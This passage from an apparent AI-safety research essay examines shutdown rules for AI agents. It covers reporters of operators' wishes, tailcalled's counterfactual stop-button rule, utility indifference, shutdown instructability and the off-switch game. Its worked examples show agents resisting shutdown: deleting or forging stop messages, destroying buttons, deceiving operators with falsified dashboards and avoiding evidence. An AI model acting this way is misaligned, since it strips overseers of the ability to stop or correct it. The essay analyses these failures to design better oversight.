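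This suggests that asking a capable agent for the probability of W could be a good way to predict its decisions. Of the three areas, the werewolf game is the closest to the plant, because the model has to judge another player's hidden role, which comes with a hidden aim. But the method can't distinguish a model's belief about what someone wants from its prediction of what a judge would answer. A model's answers could be just as coherent if it answered all sixteen prompts the way the contractor would.

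It is also unclear which belief a reporter should look for. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times from scratch, then asked for a probability several times after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. If an agent started its night at the plant again, it might arrive at a different probability, so a reporter would have to read the specific run controlling the pumps.

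A user's stated opinion can also change a model's answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found this effect in all seven models tested, and the user's level of expertise made no significant difference. A contractor who says the operators seem happy might therefore get a different answer from one who says nothing.

Harris and colleagues trained models with descriptions of the evaluator. As a control, they shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the rewards. In the addition task, models trained on the shuffled descriptions accepted 47.6% of wrong answers, about the same as models trained with no descriptions, so the improvement from matching descriptions didn't come from the extra text. Models trained with matching descriptions accepted more wrong answers as the evaluator in the prompt became easier to sway, so they had learned what different evaluators would reward. Nobody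 tested whether their answers for a strict evaluator came from their own belief about the sum or from a simulation of that evaluator, and in simple arithmetic both would give the same answer.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) asked models to work out a person's true goals from a plan and some follow-up questions. Another language model, which had been given the goals, answered the questions in the person's place. The researchers therefore knew the hidden goals exactly, which is useful for a test about wishes. But they examined only the models' output, so they couldn't compare it with the models' internal representations.

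### How to test a reporter on operators' wishes

None of these experiments tested whether a model represents its operators' wish to stop it, and a search found no others that did. Researchers could test this by combining existing methods. They would need operators with real wishes that they know, a record that is sometimes misleading about those wishes, and a model with enough other evidence to work out the truth.

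Volunteers could operate a simulated water plant with an AI agent, earning a bonus that depends on water quality. In some runs, the researchers would stage a fault. At random moments, the software would privately ask the operator whether she wanted the agent stopped. To give her a reason to answer truthfully, one answer in ten would take effect immediately. The rest would stay sealed. The agent would never see these answers.

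The software would also hold back a random half of the operators' stop messages and occasionally insert a false one. Because the failures would be random, they would not indicate what the operator wants. Other volunteers would play the contractor and judge what the operator wants from the messages alone. The agent would also see the rota, the sensor readings and what the operator did at her controls.

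The researchers would train the reporter on runs where the contractor's verdict matched the sealed answer. Friedl and colleagues proved that correct labels of this kind can't guarantee an honest reporter, so the important results would come from other runs. The table shows four kinds of test run, assuming the predictor has correctly worked out the operator's wish, and includes a reporter that has learned to detect faults instead of wishes.

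| Test run | Direct translator | Human simulator | Fault detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a fault, and the operator wants a stop, but her message is held back | Stop | Continue | Stop |
| There is no fault and she is content, but a false stop message arrives | Continue | Stop | Continue |
| There is a fault, but she wants the agent to continue while she checks a sensor | Continue | Continue | Stop |
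| There is no fault, but she wants to take over, and her message is held back | Stop | Continue | Continue |

Only the direct translator gets all four right. The researchers should also include runs where the record is accurate, or a reporter could score well by contradicting it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar control for probes that detect sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false claim. In 29% of its examples of honest answers, the model agreed with the user because the user was right. A probe that had only learned to detect agreement would get these wrong.

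A reporter can fail this test because the predictor did not infer the wish. To check for this, the researchers could train a separate probe on sealed answers from some of the runs where the contractor was wrong, and test it on the rest. Suppose the probe is right in 80% of those remaining runs, where a perfect human simulator would be right in none and a coin toss in half. If a reporter were right in 70% of 400 such runs, the standard error would be about 2.3 percentage points, so chance would be a poor explanation for its doing better than a coin toss. If the separate probe did no better than a coin toss, the researchers would learn little about the reporter from the experiment. Runs by the same volunteer tend to resemble each other, so the test should use many volunteers whose runs were not used to train the reporter.

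The reporter might also reconstruct what the agent had read and reason from that. A method like the one used with the invented biographies might prevent this. Before the runs, the researchers would train the predictor on the operators' habits, for example that Dana calls in engineers only when she is about to take over, while Lee does so every Friday. The text in a run would mention the callout but not the habits, so the reporter would need what the predictor had learned to interpret it. The researchers could give the same text to another language model without this training and see whether it did as well as the reporter.

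Finally, researchers could change the model's representation of the operator's wish, as Steele and colleagues did with beliefs. They would copy the activations that the reporter relies on from a run where the operator wants the agent stopped into one where she doesn't. If these activations represent her wish, the model should then predict that she will reach for the controls. In a run where no messages get through, its prediction of the contractor's verdict should stay the same. If only the prediction of the verdict changed, the reporter would have been reading the contractor's opinion.

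A reporter that predicted an operator's sealed answers would do as well on all these tests as one that read the operator's wish. To tell the two apart, the researchers could look for runs where an operator's sealed answer conflicts with what she does when stopping the agent costs her part of her bonus, though her behaviour isn't a perfect guide to her wish either.

A cheaper version would replace the volunteers with language models that have assigned goals, which would allow many thousands of runs. The researchers could train a reporter on these simulated operators and test it on real ones to measure how much of its honesty carried over.

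## What would a shutdown rule do if it relied on such a report?

In those tests, the reporter's answers have no effect on the agent. If a yes from the reporter can shut the agent down, the agent may benefit from changing the answer. Good test results therefore don't show how the agent will behave under a shutdown rule. How much the agent benefits depends on how the rule uses the answer.

### A rule based on the wish

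*Stop button*, a 2021 forum post by a writer who uses the name tailcalled, proposes a rule of this kind in some detail. Let B be high if a press of the button leads to the agent shutting down, say within a minute, and let V be the agent's score on its ordinary goal. The agent considers two imagined situations, one in which people want to press the button and one in which they don't. In the notation of a follow-up post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, it maximises:

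U = B_s + V_f

Here B_s is the value of B if people want to stop the agent, and V_f is the value of V if they don't.

To calculate each term, the agent fixes the variable for the human wish at a chosen value, whatever the rest of its world model implies about it, and then runs the model. This is a causal intervention, which gives different results from looking only at cases where the variable happens to have that value.

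Suppose the rule depends on a button press instead of the operators' wish to stop the agent, and a project earns 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, so its average is 5. If designers score the agent only on cases where nobody presses the button, the agent can raise the average to 10 by making every failure trigger a press, without improving the project. If they instead use a model in which the button stays unpressed in every case, the average stays at 5. Koen Holtman, a systems architect who works on AI safety, thinks Soares and colleagues' attempt at a corrigible agent failed because it used a conditional probability where it needed this kind of intervention.

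Under tailcalled's rule, an agent that blocks the button loses B_s and gains almost nothing in V_f, since nobody tries to press the button in that situation. Pressing the button itself would lower V_f. Manipulating people wouldn't help either, because the calculation fixes their wish in both situations. The post works through a list of scenarios, including these:

| What happens | B_s | V_f |
|---|---|---|
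| The agent works well, and people stop it with the button when they choose | High | High |
| The agent works so well that people destroy the button | Low | High |
| The agent kills the people who want to stop it | Low | High |
| Hostile aliens press the button, and the agent stops defending people | High | Low |
| The agent stops when people press the button, but its drones kill everyone | High | High |

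Tailcalled admits the flaw in the last row. The agent gets full credit for stopping even if a process it started continues, such as the timer that keeps adding chlorine at the plant. The rule also gives the agent a reason to keep people alive, possibly in terrible conditions, because people must be alive to want to press the button. The agent would also watch people closely for signs that they want to press the button, so that it could press the button for them. Tailcalled finds this a little obsessive, but the plant needs this behavior on the night of the lost message.

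How sure the agent has to be before it stops depends on the sizes of B and V. Suppose finishing the job is worth 10, a wanted shutdown is worth 1, and the agent is 63% sure that its operators want it stopped. Stopping is worth 0.63 and continuing is worth 0.37 × 10, or 3.7, so it continues. It would stop only if it were more than 91% sure. If a wanted shutdown were also worth 10, it would stop if it were more than 50% sure. One commenter on the post pointed out that when V is large, the agent has a reason to disable anything that might shut it down before it is sure. Tailcalled replied that designers would have to set the two values according to how bad each kind of error would be.

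Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, expected the agent to destroy the button once it was confident that nobody wanted to use it. Tailcalled agreed that this could happen if designers judged the agent on very long plans during training. They could instead make the agent choose each action as if both situations were still possible, though tailcalled thought this might cause other problems.

### Wishes that have causes

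The longest exchange under the post was with Nate Soares, the first author of *Corrigibility*, who comments there as So8res. Soares imagined two days for such an agent. On Monday its ordinary goal is going badly, so the points for being shut down look attractive, and it considers frightening people into pressing the button. It decides against this because a wish to stop it doesn't count if the agent caused it. On Tuesday it prepares to kill everyone, and people want to stop it. The agent caused this wish too, so the wish doesn't count, and it locks them out.

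An agent that counts the wishes it causes has a reason to manipulate people's wishes. But if it counts only wishes set from outside the world, it can ignore everyone, because real wishes always have causes inside the world.

Tailcalled replied that training would prevent what happens on Tuesday. In each training run, the agent starts by following its current policy in a simulated world, even when that means doing something alarming. At some point the trainers make the simulated people want to stop the agent, and score it on whether they succeed. If the people already want to stop it, this step leaves their wish unchanged. An agent that has locked itself in a lair by then loses points, even if the lair is what alarmed them.

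Soares worried more about what the agent would come to believe. People's wishes never respond to the agent's actions in training, but they do in the real world, and a capable agent would notice the difference. It might conclude that training was over and that its score no longer depended on anything real. Its good behaviour in training would then be a poor guide to what it did next. Tailcalled thought the agent would shut down too soon after people turned against it to collect much evidence of this difference.

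*Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* accepts the objection for anything more complicated than a stop button. Its example is an agent that plans the food for a meetup. Training teaches the agent that people's remarks reveal a fixed preference that it cannot influence, but in reality people tend to object to a dish just after the agent suggests it. In training, an objection follows a suggestion only by chance. If that happens one time in ten, five in a row happen about once in 100,000 runs. An agent that ignores people in those runs loses almost nothing in training, but it could end up ignoring them all the time in reality. The same could happen at the plant if operators stopped and restarted the agent many times and it kept a record of what had led up to each stop.

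By the end of the exchange, Soares agreed that an agent which assumes it can't affect whether people want to stop it sees no reason to deceive them about its purposes. He called this the core of a good idea but didn't expect it to lead to a satisfying solution. The assumption is false, and somebody could win money from the agent by betting that people will want to stop it as soon as it acts alarmingly.

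If the predictor also relies on the false assumption that the agent's conduct has no effect on the operators, it can't infer from an overdose of chlorine that they probably want the agent stopped. An honest reporter would then repeat the predictor's mistake. To avoid this, designers would need to keep an accurate model for the reporter to read and use the altered one only for choosing plans.

### Is this wish easier to specify than others?

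Designers still have to find the variable in the agent's model that represents the operators' wish to stop it. One commenter argued that the proposal makes progress only if "the human wants to press the button" is easier to specify than other wants, and found this plausible but unclear.

Tailcalled is more comfortable with simple, concrete behaviour than with human values in general, and doubts that anyone could infer those values from behaviour. Tailcalled suggests building two models, one of physics and one of people, that exchange information only through people's bodies. Designers could then replace the model of a person with a model of someone who wants to press the button. In a simple grid world, this might mean changing whether the simulated person gains or loses reward by pressing it. The replacement would have to act like a real person, or the agent might learn to let people stop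 it only if they tried to in some strange way.

This wish is probably easier to detect than most, because it has only a few possible values and often leads to a visible action within minutes. But the post sometimes refers to wanting to press the button and sometimes to trying to press it. Trying is easier to find in a model, and it covers an operator whose message is stuck in a queue, but not one who wants the agent stopped and says "carry on" because her manager is in the room. If designers choose the easier variable, they lose some of the cases that were the reason for relying on the operator's wish instead of the button.

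### Fixing the button instead

John Wentworth and David Lorell have proposed a design that intervenes on the button itself. It combines two subagents, either of which can veto any plan. One pursues the ordinary goal and plans as if the button were certain to stay unpressed, while the other aims to shut down and plans as if somebody were certain to press it. Since each treats the state of the button as fixed, neither gains by manipulating the people who might press it. Each also has an incentive to keep the button's signal accurate, because it expects the signal to favour its own goal.

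This design doesn't require anyone to infer anyone else's beliefs or wishes. Designers still have to find the variable that represents the button in the agent's model, but they can check that they have the right one by pressing the button. The design also aims to handle helpers better than tailcalled's rule does, by letting the subagent whose goal is to shut down veto a helper that would keep running after a press.

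However, each subagent plans on a false assumption, so the combined agent would bet that the button's state had nothing to do with whether anyone had tried to press it. Designers also have to decide what happens when the subagents can't agree, and how to handle a button that somebody might press at any of many times. Because this agent responds only to the button, at the plant it would obey an intruder who pressed it, and it would keep dosing on the night of the lost message.

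### What the agent gains by changing the report

Suppose designers have a good reporter and make the agent stop whenever the reporter answers "stop". Continuing is worth 10 to the agent, stopping is worth 1, and there is a 40% chance the answer will be "stop". The agent's expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 if it doesn't interfere, and 10 if it makes sure the answer is "continue". It therefore gains 3.6 by suppressing the report, and it will use any method that reduces its expected value by less than that.

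Utility indifference would give the agent an extra 9 whenever the report stops it. The agent then gets 10 either way, so it neither gains nor loses by suppressing the report. It will therefore turn off the process that supplies the reporter with data if doing so saves computing time worth 0.01. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes an agent that is similarly indifferent to its button. It ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches off only when it sees the press. It wouldn't make a serious effort to press the button itself, but it also wouldn't avoid standing on the button if somebody left it on the floor.

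Designers could penalize the agent whenever the report differs from what the operators want, W, but only on nights when they know W. If they always knew it, they wouldn't need a report. They might learn it on some nights from operators' sealed answers. If they checked one night in ten at random, a penalty of more than 0.1 would average more than 0.01 a night, assuming the report is wrong every night when its data are cut off. The agent would then have a reason to keep the report matched to the sealed answers, even when those answers are false.

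Carey and Everitt describe another weakness of utility indifference. Before any instruction to stop arrives, the agent plans as if none could, so it may build helpers that won't stop. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, scores each plan both in a world where somebody gives the instruction and in one where nobody does. The agent therefore prepares for the instruction without trying to influence whether it comes. Tailcalled's rule has the same form, with a wish in place of the instruction. But causal indifference doesn't reward the agent for keeping people informed. If the agent knows that somebody else has forged the operators' dashboard, it has no reason to tell them.

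Developers can also train an agent not to prefer a long run to a short one. Such an agent has no preference between continuing for 10 and stopping for 1, so it has no reason to suppress the report. Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained such agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents chose at random between shorter and longer games and collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that this can be very wasteful. If an agent can reach a second coin only by pressing a button that extends the game, it will often leave the coin behind, and the loss grows as the longer game offers more coins.

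### Changing the record or changing minds

How an agent would suppress a report depends on the kind of reporter it has. A human simulator answers from the record, so the agent can change the simulator's answer without changing what the operators want. If the agent deletes the operators' message and fills the log with routine updates, the simulator answers "continue" even though the operators still want the agent stopped. A forged message from the operators would also make the simulator answer "stop".

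Deleting the message doesn't change a direct translator's report, because the predictor represents both the message and the agent's deletion of it. To get a truthful report of "continue", the agent has to change what the operators want. It could persuade them that the laboratory has made a mistake, or falsify the readings on their dashboard before they notice anything wrong.

Deceiving the operators is usually harder for the agent than deleting a message, which is an advantage of having a direct translator. Suppose deleting a message lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 and deceiving the operators lowers it by 2. When suppression raises its utility by 3.6, both are worth doing. If the chance of a "stop" answer is only 20%, suppression raises its utility by 1.8, and only the deletion is worth doing.

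But once messages no longer control the shutdown, an agent that wants to keep running has more reason to deceive its operators. If it blocked a message, the operators would still know that they wanted it stopped and might cut the power, whereas deceived operators would have no reason to try. Making W* the trigger would remove the reward for this deception, but the shutdown would then depend on a forecast of how the operators would react to the truth.

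An agent can also affect an honest report by avoiding evidence. Before it reads the rota, the agent at the plant gives a probability of about 4% that its operators want it stopped. There is about a 5% chance that the rota will show a callout, which would raise the probability to 63% and change the answer to "stop". If being stopped would lower the agent's utility by 9, leaving the rota unread avoids an average loss of nearly 0.5. The report would still be honest, but the predictor would have less information.

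Designers could prevent this by using a separate predictor that reads the rota whether or not the agent does. Tailcalled's rule gives the agent a reason to read the rota, because the agent earns points for stopping when people want it to stop and for working when they don't.

### Using the report only as an extra reason to stop

A more cautious rule would stop the agent if somebody pressed the button or if the reporter's output was "stop". An output of "continue" would never cancel a press. The table compares the rules, assuming that nobody tampers with the reporter and counting a message that reaches the agent as a press.

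| Rule | Stop message lost | Intruder presses the button | Forged dashboard reassures the operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button only | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Report only, direct translator | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Report only, human simulator | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Button or report, direct translator | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| Button or report, human simulator | Continues | Stops | Continues |

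In these cases, the combined rule with a human simulator does no worse than the button alone, so designers could adopt the rule before they knew which kind of reporter they had. An agent could not use the report to argue that its operators didn't mean to press the button. However, an intruder can still stop the plant, and so can a reporter that wrongly answers "stop".

The shutdown rule works better with a probability than with a yes or no. Suppose a missed stop is 20 times as bad for the operators as an unnecessary one. If p is the probability that the operators want a stop, stopping is better when 20p > 1 − p, which means p is above 1/21, or just under 5%. The agent should then keep running at 4% and stop at 63%. A reporter that gave only its best guess would answer "continue" at every probability below 50%, even where stopping is better. However, about 16 in 17 stops made at 6% would be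 unnecessary, and operators might soon disconnect the reporter. Phoning the control room would be less disruptive than stopping, as long as the call didn't go through the broken relay.

Stopping an agent can also do harm. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that runs an electricity network, which could be dangerous to simply switch off. They think a good shutdown ends the agent's influence and responsibly returns control to people. At the plant, this would mean keeping the pumps at a safe setting until the engineers took over.

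The combined rule doesn't remove the agent's reason to suppress the report. An agent that prefers to keep running now has to prevent both a press and a "stop" answer, and if the reporter is a direct translator, the agent can prevent both by deceiving the operators.

### Keeping people informed and obeying them

Carey and Everitt would leave the decision with people. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

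- *Obedience:* If people request a stop, the agent and any helpers it has created are certain to stop.
- *Vigilance:* The agent ensures that people request a stop whenever, given what they can see and how the agent actually behaves, they would be better off if it stopped.
- *Caution:* Stopping the agent would, on average, leave people no worse off than some neutral level.

The conditions include caution because an agent could otherwise make itself so indispensable that nobody would dare to stop it. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all the conditions has an expected benefit to people of at least zero.

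Their definition of obedience applies to any request the operators make, even if the agent never receives it. By this standard, the agent at the plant disobeyed when it kept dosing while the message was in the queue. To obey, it would need to keep the relay working or learn of the request some other way. A reporter on W could be a useful backup.

Vigilance rules out some kinds of deception. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chlorine is dangerous on 10% of nights and the agent always makes the dashboard show a normal level. Letting the agent run is worth 5 to the operators on a safe night and −100 on a dangerous one, and stopping it is worth 0. When the dashboard looks normal, letting it run is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5 on average, which is worse than stopping it. Operators who let it run are therefore not vigilant, and the agent fails the condition.

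If an outsider forges the dashboard on one night in 1,000 instead, and the chlorine is safe on all the others, the average is about 4.9. The operators can let the agent run every night, including the night of the forgery, and still count as vigilant. Under the definition, an agent that knows about the forgery doesn't have to tell them. The definition also allows the agent some manipulation, as long as it does enough good to make up for it. Carey and Everitt's example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

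Even so, Carey and Everitt prove that if an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance, people do at least as well with it as they would by shutting it down. This holds even after their values change, provided the change doesn't make them less vigilant. An agent that stops according to its own estimate of their values doesn't give them this guarantee.

Such an agent is hard to build directly, because vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for people. If designers could specify that, they could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest partial methods, such as having AI advisers debate a plan, training agents to explain the consequences of their plans, and using interpretability tools to detect lies.

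A reporter would fit well among these methods if operators asked it about the dashboard instead of about W. The agent would still gain by corrupting the answer, but operators could check some answers by sampling the water.

### An agent that learns from being switched off

Another approach is to make the agent unsure what is good for people, so that it treats an attempt to stop it as useful information. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in the off-switch game (2017). In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off.

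Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −5. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5, or 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always makes the right choice, waiting is worth 6, because the person allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad. Waiting is worth the most, so the robot leaves the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot has an incentive to follow a person who gives the best possible instructions.

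Carey and Everitt note that this can fail if the person is less rational or the robot starts with inaccurate beliefs. If the person makes the wrong choice 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3.6 (0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 5), so the robot does better by acting immediately.

Now suppose the person is wrong only 5% of the time, but the robot is 99% sure that its action is good. If the person reaches for the switch, the robot's confidence falls only to about 84%. Acting still has an expected value of about 7.6, so the robot treats the warning as a mistake and goes ahead, even if the action is in fact harmful.

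Holtman points out that such agents become less corrigible as they learn more, because they need people's instructions less. He suggests limiting how much they learn, but knows of little work on how to do this.

An honest report about W wouldn't solve this problem. The robot knows that the person wants to switch it off, and a direct translator would report that correctly, but the robot keeps going because it thinks the person is wrong. Its designers would need a rule that makes it stop when people want it to, even when it disagrees. A report on what the robot thinks is good for people might be more useful, because it could reveal the mistaken 99% before anyone had to try to switch the robot off.

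### Replacing the button with a request

Thorstad uses a similar idea in his 2026 version of the shutdown problem, which replaces the button with a shutdown request. He is answering a theorem by Thornley about agents that can prevent or cause the press of a button. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens if nobody presses the button will reliably prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not whether it has tampered with the button.

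Thorstad replies that a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but when he tells the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. For an AI agent, a request is also evidence that continuing might be catastrophic. Suppose the agent sees a 0.1% chance that continuing will cause a disaster valued at −1,000. Continuing is otherwise worth 10, and stopping is worth 1. The expected value of continuing is about 9, so the agent prefers to continue. If people are fifty times as likely to request a stop when a disaster is coming, a request raises the agent's estimate of the chance of disaster to nearly 5%. The expected value of continuing falls to about −38, so the agent stops.

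This works only if the agent thinks the people asking it to stop may know something it doesn't. In the story of the mixed-up bottles, the agent's sensors show the water is fine. If the agent has also worked out that the laboratory made a mistake, it learns nothing new about the water from the request and has no reason of this kind to stop.

Thorstad also argues that an agent that cares about respecting people's preferences would distinguish between preventing a shutdown before anyone has asked for one and preventing it afterwards. Such an agent might stop even if it were sure the laboratory was wrong. Thorstad thinks anyone who predicts catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs to explain why agents would misunderstand human preferences so badly or care so little about them. That is a fair challenge, but a designer who wants to rely on an agent's respect for preferences also needs evidence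 that training has produced it.

A request is much easier to observe than a wish, and designers don't have to find it among the predictor's variables. But a request, like a button press, can come from an intruder or fail to arrive.
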